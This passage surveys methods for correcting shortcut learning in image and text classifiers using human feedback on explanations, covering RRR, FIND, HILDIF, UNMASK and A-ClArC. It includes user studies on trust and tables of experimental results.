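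The researchers evaluated the explanations with a wrong-reason score, which is the share of the marked area where the attribution exceeds a threshold. For example, if 4 of the 16 pixels in a corner square exceed the threshold, the score is 25%. The results below are for Fashion-MNIST with corner squares. A network trained on images without the squares reached 89.1% accuracy.

| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Wrong-reason score, input gradient (%) | Same, Grad-CAM (%) | Same, LIME (%) |
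|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.3 | 25.0 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| RRR | 89.4 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 27.4 |
| RRR with Grad-CAM | 78.6 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 38.1 |
| RBR | 87.6 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 34.9 |
| CDEP | 76.7 | 15.9 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| HINT | 58.2 | 29.4 | 27.8 | 51.4 |
| Counterexamples | 87.7 | 8.1 | 24.4 | 31.1 |

RRR removed all attribution on the square according to input gradients, the explanation it was trained on, but not according to the other two methods. A user who saw only input gradients would conclude that the correction was complete, while one who saw LIME would keep correcting. The first user's conclusion fits the accuracy better, since the network did as well as one that had never seen a square. But after RRR with Grad-CAM, a user who saw only the Grad-CAM maps could stop too early, because the maps looked almost clean while accuracy was still ten points short. One type of explanation is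 therefore not enough to decide when to stop, and Friedrich and colleagues suggest mixing several in future methods.

None of the methods improved accuracy on the ISIC skin images. This is weak evidence against them, because the researchers had removed all images with plasters from the test set, so relying on plasters could hardly lower accuracy there. After networks were trained with RRR not to rely on plasters, their attribution maps highlighted the dark corners of some photographs. These corners are a second possible shortcut, which nobody had marked and which a single round of masks would have missed.

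The comparison also included careless feedback. In the next table, "half" means that the masks cover only the top half of the square (for counterexamples, only this half was altered). "Unrelated" means that the masks cover a small area containing neither the square nor the garment, so they should make no difference. The numbers are percentage-point changes in test accuracy compared with ordinary training.

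| Method | Correct masks | Half | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| RRR with Grad-CAM | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 |
| RBR | +29.3 | +16.0 | -37.3 |
| CDEP | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |
| HINT | -0.1 | +21.0 | -3.2 |
| Counterexamples | +29.4 | +3.4 | -1.2 |

RRR tolerated incomplete masks fairly well, but counterexamples did not, because half of the square remained in every copy and still indicated the class. CDEP gained 12.2 points from masks with no useful information. On ordinary digits, it gained 17.8 points from such masks, almost as much as from correct ones. Its good results on Decoy MNIST may therefore owe little to the human input, a problem Shrestha and colleagues also found in visual question answering.

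When Friedrich and colleagues reduced the number of masks, RRR overcame the shortcut with a few dozen random masks, while counterexamples needed considerably more, as the toy calculation would suggest. In another test, they trained a network for 50 epochs (passes through the data) without corrections before applying each method. The network recovered with every method except CDEP and RBR. This matters because developers usually discover a shortcut only after training.

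### Guidance that adapts during training

In most of these experiments, the masks existed before training, so they did not depend on what the model had learned. Annotating this way wastes effort on samples where the model already uses the right evidence. *Interactive Learning from Explanations with Adaptive Guidance* (Moazen, Lavoie-Cardinal and Durand, 2026) instead collects feedback in several rounds during training. The expert looks at the current explanations and places points where they highlight something irrelevant. The method uses these few points to estimate which parts of the image contain the real evidence.

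With a simulated expert, this method matched or exceeded the accuracy and explanation quality of methods that were given the true evidence regions from the start, and needed fewer interactions. It is unclear whether real people would place the points reliably, especially since they would have to judge maps from a half-trained model.

### How people respond to the explanations

Two small studies tested whether people care about wrong reasons when the answers are right. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students three versions of a learning session in which a model classified small black-and-white images, with identical predictions in each version. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed that the model had learned the correct rule. That share rose to 65% when the explanations converged to the rule and fell to 12% when they did not. In a larger version with 106 participants, Schramowski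 and colleagues found that wrong explanations significantly lowered trust, but correct ones did not significantly raise it compared with no explanations. Participants in these studies could not correct the model.

In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026) asked whether the order in which users see samples distorts their corrections. An earlier study had found that people who saw a system's errors first came to mistrust it, while those who saw its successes first relied on it too much. But that study's participants could not correct the system, and they chose which samples to inspect.

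Pesenti and colleagues used a made-up face detector. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box that supposedly showed where it had found a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it to the right place. The researchers measured accuracy as the share of the true face area that the participant's final box covered, and agreement as the overlap between the final box and the model's box.

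The first experiment had 359 participants, who each judged 40 images in one session. The model was right on 60% of the images overall, but its accuracy rose from 40% to 80% halfway through for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another and stayed constant for the third. The participants' corrections were on average 76%, 76% and 75% accurate, respectively. The clearest order effect was that people who saw most errors early were slightly less willing to accept a misplaced box on hard images, agreeing 19% of the time, compared with 24% in each of the other groups.

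In the second experiment, 354 participants completed two sessions of 40 images, and the researchers pretended to update the model between them. In the first session, the model was right on 40%, 60% or 80% of the images, depending on the group. Everyone saw the same second session, where participants' accuracy averaged 78% in all three groups. Their accuracy on misplaced boxes ranged from 68% to 70%, a statistically significant difference that the researchers say could be noise. Agreement did not differ significantly. Participants' ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness did not depend on order in either experiment.

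These results make order a minor concern for tasks of this kind. But finding a face requires no expertise, and a dermatologist deciding whether a dark border is part of the disease could be swayed more easily. Ordinary errors in the corrections seem more important than order effects. When participants corrected misplaced boxes, their corrections missed about 30% of the face. If training penalized everything outside the box, as the plant study did with everything outside the leaf, it would also penalize valid evidence. Friedrich and colleagues did not test masks with this fault. Their incomplete masks missed part of the shortcut, and their unrelated masks covered neither the shortcut nor the object.

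### What theory guarantees

Discriminative feature feedback, a related protocol that Dasgupta and colleagues proposed in 2018, has mathematical guarantees. For each new sample, the learner predicts a label and gives an earlier sample with that label as its explanation. If the label is wrong, the teacher gives the right one and names a feature that the new sample has and the earlier one lacks. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) gives the example of a learner that labels a horse as a zebra and points to an earlier zebra. The teacher answers that the new animal is a horse because it has no stripes.

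The guarantee depends on which teachers the learner considers possible, where a teacher is a complete rule for which labels and features to give. Bar Oz and colleagues define a dimension for each set of possible teachers and prove that it equals the smallest number of mistakes that any deterministic learner can guarantee, whatever samples arrive. In one of their models, R patterns determine the labels. Each pattern is a list of at most M features that must all be present, and samples that fit no pattern get a default label. The best learner then makes at most R·M mistakes however many samples it sees, so with two patterns of three features each, it makes at most six.

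Feature feedback can be far more informative than labels. Bar Oz and colleagues construct a problem in which a learner with feature feedback makes at most one mistake, while a deterministic learner that receives only labels can make any number of mistakes.

These bounds assume that the teacher's answers are always consistent with one of the teachers in the set, but people make errors. For some sets of teachers, a learner can still reduce its rate of avoidable mistakes towards zero despite these errors. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that no method achieves this for every set, even if the dimension is finite and the learner would do well with a perfect teacher.

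The protocol also differs from XIL in that the teacher responds only to wrong labels. The toy classifier with weights (1, 1) labels every training image correctly, so it would receive no feedback about plasters until a malignant lesion with a plaster appeared. In CAIPI, the user gives a correction before any such mistake occurs, but these theorems do not cover that kind of feedback.

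## Human debugging of text classifiers

Correcting an image classifier usually requires a separate mask for each picture. Some corrections are easier with text, because a word is the same in every document, so a person can reject a name or a punctuation mark once for the whole data set. But text classifiers also rely on cues that are not single words. Researchers have therefore asked people to judge words in the input, features inside the network that respond to many similar phrases, and training examples that strongly influenced a prediction.

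The simplest way to stop a classifier from relying on a word is to delete the word from the training data. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), a survey of such work, describes a 2016 experiment with 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups. Crowd workers looked at LIME explanations of ten predictions and picked out the words the classifier should not have used. The researchers deleted these words and retrained the classifier. They did this three times, and the classifier generalized better after each round.

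### Penalties on words

Deleting a word is too crude when the word is misleading in some texts and informative in others. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*. They took BERT, a pretrained language network, and trained it further to detect hate speech. Names of groups, such as "muslim" or "black", are common in hateful posts, and the network often classified harmless sentences containing them as hate. But deleting these names would also remove information about whom a hateful post attacks.

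The researchers instead listed 25 such words, which they took from the highest-weighted words of a simple linear classifier, and added a right-reason penalty:

total loss = L + α · Σ φ(w)²,

where the sum runs over the listed words w in the text, and φ(w) estimates how much w contributes to the score for "hate". One estimate, occlusion, is the drop in the score when the software masks the word. Another, sampling and occlusion (SOC), also replaces the neighbouring words with alternatives from a language model and averages the drop over many replacements.

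Suppose a group's name adds 2 points to the score wherever it appears, and 3 more if a dehumanizing word stands next to it. The 2 points are the shortcut, and the 3 are valid evidence. In a hateful post with both words, occlusion gives φ = 5. If one in twenty of the sampled neighbours is dehumanizing, SOC gives 2 + 3/20 = 2.15. After training removes the shortcut, the occlusion penalty is still 3² = 9, so it continues to penalize the valid evidence, while the SOC penalty is only about 0.02.

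Kennedy and colleagues trained classifiers on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. They measured false positives on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contain the listed words and presumably no hate speech outside quotations.

| Training | F1 on Gab posts (%) | False positives on news articles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 22.2 |
| Listed words deleted | 63.4 | 10.2 |
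| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 10.6 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 16.8 |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 9.9 |

The stronger SOC penalty more than halved the false positives. Deletion did about as well on the news articles, but the network then found only 60% of the hateful Gab posts, compared with 67% after ordinary training. The differences in F1 are less certain, because scores varied by several points between training runs. They also only partly support the argument for SOC. At α = 0.1, the occlusion penalty had a lower F1 than SOC because it produced more false positives, but it found just as many hateful posts. A loss of valid evidence should have made it miss more of them.

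With the SOC penalty, "poisoned" and "infection" became much more important to the network, as one would hope. "Stayed" also became much more important, but it has no obvious connection with hate and may be a new shortcut.

This list of words was fixed before training. *XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022) presents an interface for correcting a network after training. Users see the importance of each word in one text, or a ranking of words for the whole task, and click words to remove or add emphasis. The software then retrains the network with a target importance of 0 for words that lost emphasis and 1 for words that gained it.

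Lee and colleagues tested the retraining with existing annotations instead of live users. In sentiment analysis, annotations marking words in individual texts raised accuracy on a second collection of film reviews from 82.0% to as much as 94.5%. For hate speech, the simulated feedback was a general instruction to ignore group names. The results on three other collections ranged from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 3.4, depending on the form of the penalty and on whether it covered correct predictions, incorrect ones or both. Even a reasonable list of words to ignore therefore may not improve accuracy on new data.

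### Disabling learned features

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, asked people to judge a network's internal features instead of its explanations for single texts. They used a small convolutional network with 30 features, each of which detects phrases of two, three or four words. A final layer computes the class probabilities p = softmax(W·f + b), where f holds the values of the 30 features and W has one weight for each feature and class. The method has four steps:

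1. **Summarize.** The software collects the phrases in the training texts that activate a feature and shows them as a word cloud, with stronger phrases in larger print.
2. **Judge.** Ten crowd workers each say which class the phrases are relevant to, or that they could belong to either.
3. **Disable.** If the majority's answer differs from the class that the feature supports according to W, the software switches the feature off. The final layer becomes softmax((W ⊙ Q)·f + b), where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and Q contains ones except for zeros in the columns of disabled features.
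4. **Retrain.** The software keeps the feature detectors fixed and trains the final layer again on the original data.

The original data still contain the shortcut, so without Q the last step could restore the weights that people had rejected. Q prevents this for the disabled features, but a remaining feature that responds to the shortcut can still gain weight.

The first experiment tested whether people can judge features from word clouds. The researchers trained networks on very little data (500 restaurant reviews or 100 product reviews) so that some features would be poor. Workers rated the features, and the researchers disabled the best, middle or worst ten. For restaurant reviews, disabling the best ten lowered macro F1 (the mean F1 score across classes) from 0.732 to 0.676, while disabling the worst ten raised it to 0.743. For product reviews, macro F1 fell from 0.829 to 0.744 without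 the best ten and to 0.821 without the worst ten. The workers could identify useful features, but removing the poor ones brought little or no benefit.

The second experiment concerned gender bias and used two tasks, telling from a short biography whether someone is a surgeon or a nurse and detecting abusive posts. Workers were told not to treat gendered words as evidence for a class. The bias measures in the table add up two differences from the overall error rate, one for texts that mention men and one for texts that mention women. After the workers gave their judgements, a single annotator applied a stricter rule and disabled every feature whose main phrases contained gendered words.

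| Task and measure | Before | After crowd feedback | After the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies: false-positive bias | 0.250 | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| Biographies: false-negative bias | 0.338 | 0.149 | 0.085 |
| Biographies: macro F1 | 0.950 | 0.934 | 0.933 |
| Abusive posts: false-positive bias | 0.232 | 0.303 | 0.205 |
| Abusive posts: false-negative bias | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.184 |
| Abusive posts: macro F1 | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.743 |

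Crowd feedback reduced the bias for biographies but increased it for abusive posts. Many features in the abuse task responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible". Neither the crowd feedback nor the stricter rule could separate the gendered part of a feature from the abusive part. The workers reasonably judged the phrases relevant to abuse, so the features stayed. The stricter rule removed the features, along with valid evidence of abuse, and lowered macro F1 by four points.

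The third experiment tested networks on data from a new source. A network that distinguished Christian from atheist posts in 20 Newsgroups relied heavily on the names of people who wrote or appeared in the posts. Crowd feedback disabled about 14 of its 30 features. Macro F1 then fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on the original collection but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about religion. The gains were much smaller for a sentiment classifier trained on clothing reviews, which had no such obvious artifact. Workers rejected six features, including one for phrases like "my 3 year old", which often occur in positive reviews, and macro F1 on music reviews rose from 0.695 to 0.701.

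The method depends on word clouds that describe the features accurately. In a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, disabling the ten best-rated features barely changed macro F1 on restaurant reviews (from 0.799 to 0.798). Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that the word clouds for this type of network were inaccurate. The number of features is another obstacle, since the standard version of BERT has 768 before its final layer. For BERT, the researchers suggest instead disabling attention heads, the units that determine which words the network combines.

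### Judging influential training examples

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not follow from "The lawyer thanked the judge", but a network that relies on shared words will predict that it does. Marking a word as irrelevant does not help here, because every word matters and the network's mistake is ignoring their order. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts* (2020) points out that word importance shows which inputs mattered but not why, and uses influential training examples instead.

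An influence function estimates how the loss on a test example x would change if a training example z had slightly more weight in training:

influence = −∇L(x)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z).

The gradients are with respect to the network's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A negative value means that more training on z should reduce the error on x. Calculating this value exactly takes too much computation for a large network, so *FastIF* (2020) introduced a faster approximation. Further training on influential examples, without human feedback, improved accuracy by 2.5% on HANS, a test set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts in inference.

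In *HILDIF*, Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) added a human judgement. They chose five validation examples as anchors and found the training examples with the most helpful influence on each. A user scored each of these examples from 1 to 5 according to whether it shared the anchor's shortcut, such as word overlap. The software made 10·s copies of an example with score s, rewording them with synonyms or by translating them into another language and back. The researchers then trained BERT further on these copies.

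The table shows accuracy on HANS pairs whose hypothesis does not follow from the premise. In the first column, the hypothesis reuses words from the premise. In the second, the hypothesis is an unbroken sequence of words from the premise, and in the third, it is a complete grammatical part of the premise. The three corrected networks used 20 training examples per anchor.

| Training | Shared words (%) | Word sequence (%) | Grammatical part (%) |
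|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 1.3 | 5.7 |
| HILDIF, hand-picked anchors | 20.8 | 18.8 | 41.6 |
| Same anchors, every example scored 5 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 32.3 |
| HILDIF, random anchors | 2.1 | 4.2 | 19.2 |

The user's scores made a large difference in the first two columns. Extra data does not explain this, because giving every example the top score produces the most copies possible. But random guessing would reach 50%, so the shortcut remained strong even in the best version. That version also became slightly worse on pairs whose hypothesis does follow. Over both kinds of pairs, accuracy in the shared-words category rose only from about 50% to 57%.

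One expert gave all the scores, and most of the benefit required anchors that the researchers had picked because they contained known shortcuts. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about finding unknown shortcuts. A comparison with random scores, like the random-mask controls in visual question answering, would have shown how much the expert's judgement mattered apart from the effect of reducing the number of copies.

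Influence functions can also help people find bad labels. Teso and colleagues describe CINCER, which shows a user a suspicious new example alongside the training examples that make its label look wrong, and lets the user relabel the new example or the training examples. *InfFeed* (2024) uses influence to choose which automatically labelled examples annotators should check.

### What experiments with real users had shown

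The 2021 survey lists 15 studies that used human feedback on explanations to correct a language model. Ten had real participants, four simulated the feedback, and one did not report how it obtained the feedback. Several of the studies with participants showed that non-experts could use explanations to improve a classifier, but they did not show that this works for difficult faults in large networks. Only two of the 15 studies used pretrained language networks such as BERT. All used English data, and a third of them used 20 Newsgroups, whose artifacts are easy to spot. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni repeat the criticism that simple preprocessing, such as deleting punctuation and names, could have removed many of the faults in these tests. They also found no study that measured the combined cost of producing explanations, collecting feedback and updating the model.

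The survey's evidence suggests some limits on what feedback to ask people for. People tend to correct the few features that differ most from their expectations and ignore the rest, and non-experts are bad at adjusting numerical weights. In one early study, participants understood keywords and rules more easily than explanations based on similar training examples, which is a concern for HILDIF. Corrections that improve individual predictions can also collectively make the model worse.

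Findings on trust conflicted. In one study, being able to give feedback restored some of the trust that people had lost after seeing a poor model's explanations. In another, giving feedback reduced trust whether or not the system improved. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports two text experiments on this question, one with 144 crowd workers and one with 94 computing students. A simple classifier labelled textbook passages as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that contributed most to each label. One group of participants only reviewed the results, another corrected labels and rated the highlighted words, and a third also chose better words. The researchers told the second and third groups that the system would learn from their feedback between rounds, but it never changed, and its accuracy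 stayed at 80%.

Participants in all groups nevertheless thought that the classifier had become more accurate by the last round. Their trust and estimates of its accuracy did not depend significantly on the kind of feedback they gave. In a companion experiment on finding faces in images, where errors are obvious, participants thought that a system that also did not change had become worse. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people come to accept the system's reasoning when they judge words, because such judgments are partly a matter of opinion. This explanation is tentative, since they did not vary subjectivity separately from the task. Because users may see progress where there is none, the decision to stop a correction loop should be based on tests of the model.

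### Human rationales and newer language models

Several recent methods use rationales, which are the words an annotator marks as the reason for a label. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained BERT on 20,148 posts with an extra loss that pushes the weights of one attention head to match the rationales. The score for overlap between attention and rationales rose from 0.130 for ordinary BERT to 0.539, while accuracy barely changed, from 69.0% to 69.6%.

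Effects on bias were mixed. The network missed fewer toxic posts aimed at particular groups, but it became worse at telling toxic posts from harmless ones when both mentioned a group, with its AUC falling from 0.762 to 0.714. This may be because annotators mark the group's name as part of the evidence in a hateful post, so the extra loss directs attention to the same words that Kennedy and colleagues penalized. Another method hides parts of the rationales and trains BERT to predict them before it learns the main task. Its overlap score was only 0.141, but its AUC on the same test was 0.815. As with images, the model whose explanations looked most human did not handle the difficult cases best.

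*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) likewise describes earlier results as mixed and notes that training with rationales does not always improve classification in a new domain.

People can also put their reasons into a large language model's instructions instead of retraining it. *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on a classification task. With human-written rationales and ten examples in the instructions, the F1 score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3 rose by 18%, but that of the newer Claude Sonnet 3.7 fell by 24%. Rationales written by a language model gave larger and more reliable gains. Both models are now old, but the results show that an explanation that helps one model can harm another's performance.

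### Shortcuts that no single word carries

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni warned in 2021 that feedback on words may not help with natural language inference, where the shortcuts concern the relation between two sentences. One study in their survey let people write rules about combinations of words, such as that "dumb" directly before a hateful word should count for more. Such rules can express some relations, but writing them takes more skill. *Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?* (2023) used an interactive tool to diagnose inference models and grouped the shortcuts it found under semantic relevance, logical fallacies and bias, none of which is simply a list of words.

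*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for shortcuts. A language model proposes patterns as short programs that return yes or no for any text, and statistical tests select the patterns associated with a label. Another language model then edits texts to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label. If the classifier's confidence in the label associated with the pattern drops, the classifier was using the pattern.

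On an inference data set, the search selected ten patterns, including three forms of word overlap between the sentences, negation in the hypothesis, and the length of the hypothesis. BERT used nine of the ten, and RoBERTa, a similar network with more extensive pretraining, used six. Neither used the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it was strongly associated with one label. A person who marked those words because of that association would have been correcting a fault the networks did not have.

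Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the search to pairs of preferred and rejected answers from language models. In one subset, nine of the ten strongest patterns were not about particular words, and most concerned length and formatting. They did not test whether any model relied on these patterns.

The objection to word-level feedback therefore holds for natural language inference and probably for judging long answers, but group names in hate speech and people's names in newsgroup posts remain suitable targets. FIND can handle some shortcuts that single words cannot, because its features respond to short phrases, but a four-word phrase cannot represent overlap between two sentences or the length of a text. A program that returns yes or no can represent both, and running it on every text labels the artifacts automatically. The programs fail for shortcuts in topic or writing style, which Ravuru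 and Srivastava say their method cannot detect, so people would have to label examples of those by hand.

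## Adding the artifact direction during fine-tuning

An artifact label gives less information than a mask because it doesn't show where in the sample the shortcut feature is. But labels are enough to compute a CAV, which a developer can use to add the feature to the activations of samples that lack it. Augmentative class artifact compensation (A-ClArC) fine-tunes a network on these altered activations. Anders and colleagues introduced it in a 2019 preprint, and the journal version followed in 2022. It belongs to a family of methods that identify an artifact, estimate a model of it and change the classifier to compensate for it, as described in *Class Artifact Compensation*, a summary from Fraunhofer HHI, the German institute behind much of this work.

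### A cue that every class shares

A cue carries no information about the class if it is equally common in all classes. In the ISIC collection, only benign images show plasters, so an image with a plaster is certain to be benign. If every image had a plaster, the probability that an image with a plaster is benign would be 89.5%, the share of benign images in the collection, so detecting plasters would not help a network classify images.

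A developer could try to reach this state by pasting plasters onto the images. Like the counterexamples in CAIPI, this requires software that can edit each image convincingly, and some shortcut features, such as the tint of a particular scanner, are hard to paste. A-ClArC instead adds the same artifact direction to every sample's activations at one layer of the network.

The change is a function called the artifact model:

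h(x) = (I − vvᵀ)x + vvᵀz.

Here x holds the sample's activations at the chosen layer, I is the identity matrix, v is the CAV scaled to length 1, and z is the mean activation of the samples that contain the artifact. The product vvᵀx is the part of x that lies along v. The first term therefore removes any artifact the sample already has, and the second adds the average amount, leaving the part of x perpendicular to v unchanged.

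In the toy skin-lesion model, v = (0, 1) and z = (1, 3), so h replaces the second number with 3. A benign lesion without a plaster moves from (1, 0) to (1, 3), and a malignant one from (-1, 0) to (-1, 3). A benign lesion with a plaster is already at (1, 3), so h leaves it unchanged. A plaster twice as strong as the average, at (1, 6), would also move to (1, 3), so the strength of the signal is no longer informative either.

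The same formula removes plasters if z is the mean of the samples without the artifact. The developer can then leave the formula in the finished network without retraining, a method called projective ClArC (P-ClArC). The augmentative version requires retraining because, as Delzer and Bender explain, the uncorrected network associates the artifact with one class and would tend to put every altered sample in that class.

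### The algorithm and one training step

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a layer l and compute v and z from its activations.
2. Freeze layers 1 to l, so that their weights no longer change.
3. Pass the training samples through the frozen layers and, with a set probability, apply h to the result.
4. Compute the ordinary loss with the original labels and update only the layers after l.

The method adds nothing to the loss and needs only one forward pass per sample. Dreyer and colleagues therefore estimate that it requires as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, whereas the RRR penalty on input gradients made training about 73% slower for VGG-16.

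In the toy model, the two numbers are the output of the frozen layers, and the weights w1 and w2 are the part that still trains. With w = (1, 1), the artifact model raises the malignant lesion's score from -1 to 2, which gives "benign" a probability of 0.88. The label is still "malignant", so y = 0, and the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the weights is

(p − y) · (-1, 3) = (-0.88, 2.64).

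One gradient step of size 0.5 changes w from (1, 1) to about (1.44, -0.32). The altered lesion now scores about -2.40, and the classifier classifies it correctly again.

This single step goes too far by making w2 negative, so a plaster counts as evidence of cancer, which is no more valid than the original shortcut. The plaster entry in this sample is three times as large as the lesion entry, so w2 moves three times as far as w1. Benign samples with plasters push w2 back up, whether the plaster was in the photograph or came from h. For example, the new weights give the benign sample (1, 3) a score of only 0.48, and a step of the same size on this sample moves the weights to about (1.63, 0.25). If the two classes contribute equally, their opposite effects on w2 balance at w2 = 0 for any value of w1.

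Adding h moves a sample by the full size of a plaster, so it also exposes a fault that gradient penalties miss. The curved classifier described earlier had gradients that looked sound at every training image, but it would still give a malignant lesion with an added plaster a score of 2, producing a large loss.

### Why the insertion is random

Dreyer and colleagues, and Delzer and Bender, describe A-ClArC as adding the artifact to every sample, while the original algorithm adds it at random. The difference matters if the classifier has a constant term b, as nearly all networks do. The toy score is then w1·a1 + w2·a2 + b. If a2 is 3 in every training sample, the loss depends only on the sum 3·w2 + b, so w2 = 1 with b = -3 fits exactly as well as w2 = 0 with b = 0. But the first model still relies on plasters. Once h is removed after training, it gives a benign lesion without a plaster a score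 of 1 − 3 = -2 and classifies it as malignant. Random insertion mixes samples at a2 = 0 with samples at a2 = 3, so the two solutions no longer have the same loss.

Some of the original correlation survives, however. With an insertion probability of 50%, plasters appear in 75% of the benign samples (the half that already had them, plus half of the rest) and in 50% of the malignant ones. Plasters are now only 1.5 times as common in benign samples as in malignant ones, which originally had none. But malignant samples are still twice as likely to lack a plaster (50% against 25%), as in the original data. Raising the insertion probability to 90% makes plasters almost equally common in benign and malignant samples (95% and 90%), but malignant samples are still twice as likely to lack one. If the lesion evidence is sometimes ambiguous, a well-fitted classifier would therefore keep a small positive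 w2.

### Why the earlier layers must stay frozen

The CAV describes the activations of layer l when the developer computed the CAV. Delzer and Bender warn that if the layers up to l keep training, the network may learn a new representation in which the artifact no longer lies along v.

Suppose the earlier layers can leak some of the plaster signal into the lesion activation, so that a1 is the lesion evidence plus c times the plaster signal, with c = 0 at the start. Suppose also that the later layers have already reached the sound weights (1, 0). A benign lesion with a real plaster is at (1 + 3c, 3) and scores 1 + 3c, so raising c reduces its loss. A malignant lesion with an added plaster stays at (-1, 3), because h acts after the leak and changes only the second number. No training image shows a malignant lesion with a real plaster, so nothing opposes the increase. At c = 1, a new patient's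 malignant lesion with a plaster would be at (2, 3) and score 2. The classifier would repeat its original mistake of classifying such a lesion as benign, even though the weights after layer l would look corrected.

Freezing prevents this, but it also limits the repair, because the frozen layers still encode plasters and only the later layers learn to disregard them. If the frozen layers never learned to represent the lesion well, the later layers have no better features to use. Dreyer and colleagues mention that a developer could unfreeze the whole network afterwards and train it on clean data, but this again requires enough clean samples.

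### The choice of layer

The best layer depends on the artifact and the network. Deeper layers often separate high-level concepts from one another, as Delzer and Bender note, but shallower ones may represent some concepts better. A watermark that always has the same shape, colour and position is a fixed pattern of pixels, so one direction in pixel space can represent it. One such direction represents a watermark poorly if its position varies. Suppose the watermark is a single pixel of value 1 that can appear at any of 100 positions in a dark image. The average over all positions is an image with a value of 0.01 everywhere, and its cosine similarity to any actual watermark is only 0.1. Adding this average to a sample brightens the whole image very slightly without inserting anything that resembles the watermark. A deeper layer may have a unit that responds to the watermark wherever it appears,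 in which case one direction in that layer can represent it.

Deeper layers increasingly mix the artifact with other evidence, because each layer combines the evidence from the one before. At the end of the toy model, the lesion and the plaster have merged into a single score, so no direction there represents the plaster alone. Adding the direction at a deeper layer also leaves fewer layers to retrain. The useful layers lie between the point where the network first represents the artifact as one thing and the point where it mixes the artifact with valid evidence.

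There is no known rule for choosing the layer in advance. Dreyer and colleagues used the last convolutional layer in all their experiments, reasoning that concepts are most likely to be separate there, but they say this may not always be the best choice and that the question remains open. A developer can test several layers, but only with data on which good and bad corrections give different results.

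### A test that uses the training direction

A developer could build a poisoned test set by adding the artifact to the activations with the same CAV used in training. A good result would show that the later layers have learned to ignore the direction v, but not that a real watermark moves the activations along v.

The toy model shows that adding the estimated direction can differ greatly from adding a real artifact. In the earlier example with widely varying lighting, a linear classifier gave a direction v proportional to (-1, 1) instead of (0, 1). With this v, the artifact model moves the malignant lesion from (-1, 0) to (-1.5, 0.5). The original weights (1, 1) give both points a score of -1, and the shift would leave every other sample's score unchanged too, because (1, 1) is perpendicular to (-1, 1). The uncorrected classifier would therefore pass this test perfectly, and fine-tuning on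 such samples would provide no training signal to correct it. A real plaster would still move the lesion to (-1, 3) and change the prediction to "benign".

A stronger test puts the artifact into the input and lets the network process it from the first layer. Dreyer and colleagues did this for three of four data sets, with CAVs computed from the covariance between activations and artifact labels:

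- **Bone Age:** the network estimates a child's age group from an X-ray of the hand, and the artifact is increased brightness.
- **ISIC:** the artifact is a hidden message in the least significant bits of the pixel values, which people can hardly see.
- **ImageNet:** the network classifies photographs from a large general collection, and the artifact is a timestamp like those that digital cameras print on pictures.
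- **CelebA:** the network predicts hair colour from photographs of celebrities. Collars seldom occur with blonde hair in this collection, so the researchers inserted nothing and tested on existing pictures with collars.

In the first three, only one class had the artifact by design. The table compares test accuracies, in percent, after ten epochs of ordinary fine-tuning or A-ClArC.

| Data set | Network | With artifact: ordinary | With artifact: A-ClArC | Clean: ordinary | Clean: A-ClArC |
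|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone Age | VGG-16 | 49.8 | 69.0 | 78.8 | 77.8 |
| Bone Age | ResNet-18 | 46.3 | 57.4 | 75.1 | 74.8 |
| Bone Age | EfficientNet-B0 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 78.2 | 78.0 |
| ISIC | VGG-16 | 34.9 | 49.5 | 76.2 | 75.2 |
| ISIC | ResNet-18 | 56.8 | 65.0 | 81.8 | 77.1 |
| ISIC | EfficientNet-B0 | 62.9 | 72.8 | 84.2 | 77.7 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 43.5 | 60.9 | 68.7 | 67.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 52.9 | 63.3 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
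| ImageNet | EfficientNet-B0 | 53.2 | 69.9 | 73.9 | 71.4 |
| CelebA | VGG-16 | 82.8 | 90.4 | 93.7 | 93.0 |
| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 58.3 | 62.9 | 96.8 | 96.1 |
| CelebA | EfficientNet-B0 | 58.3 | 60.6 | 96.6 | 96.7 |

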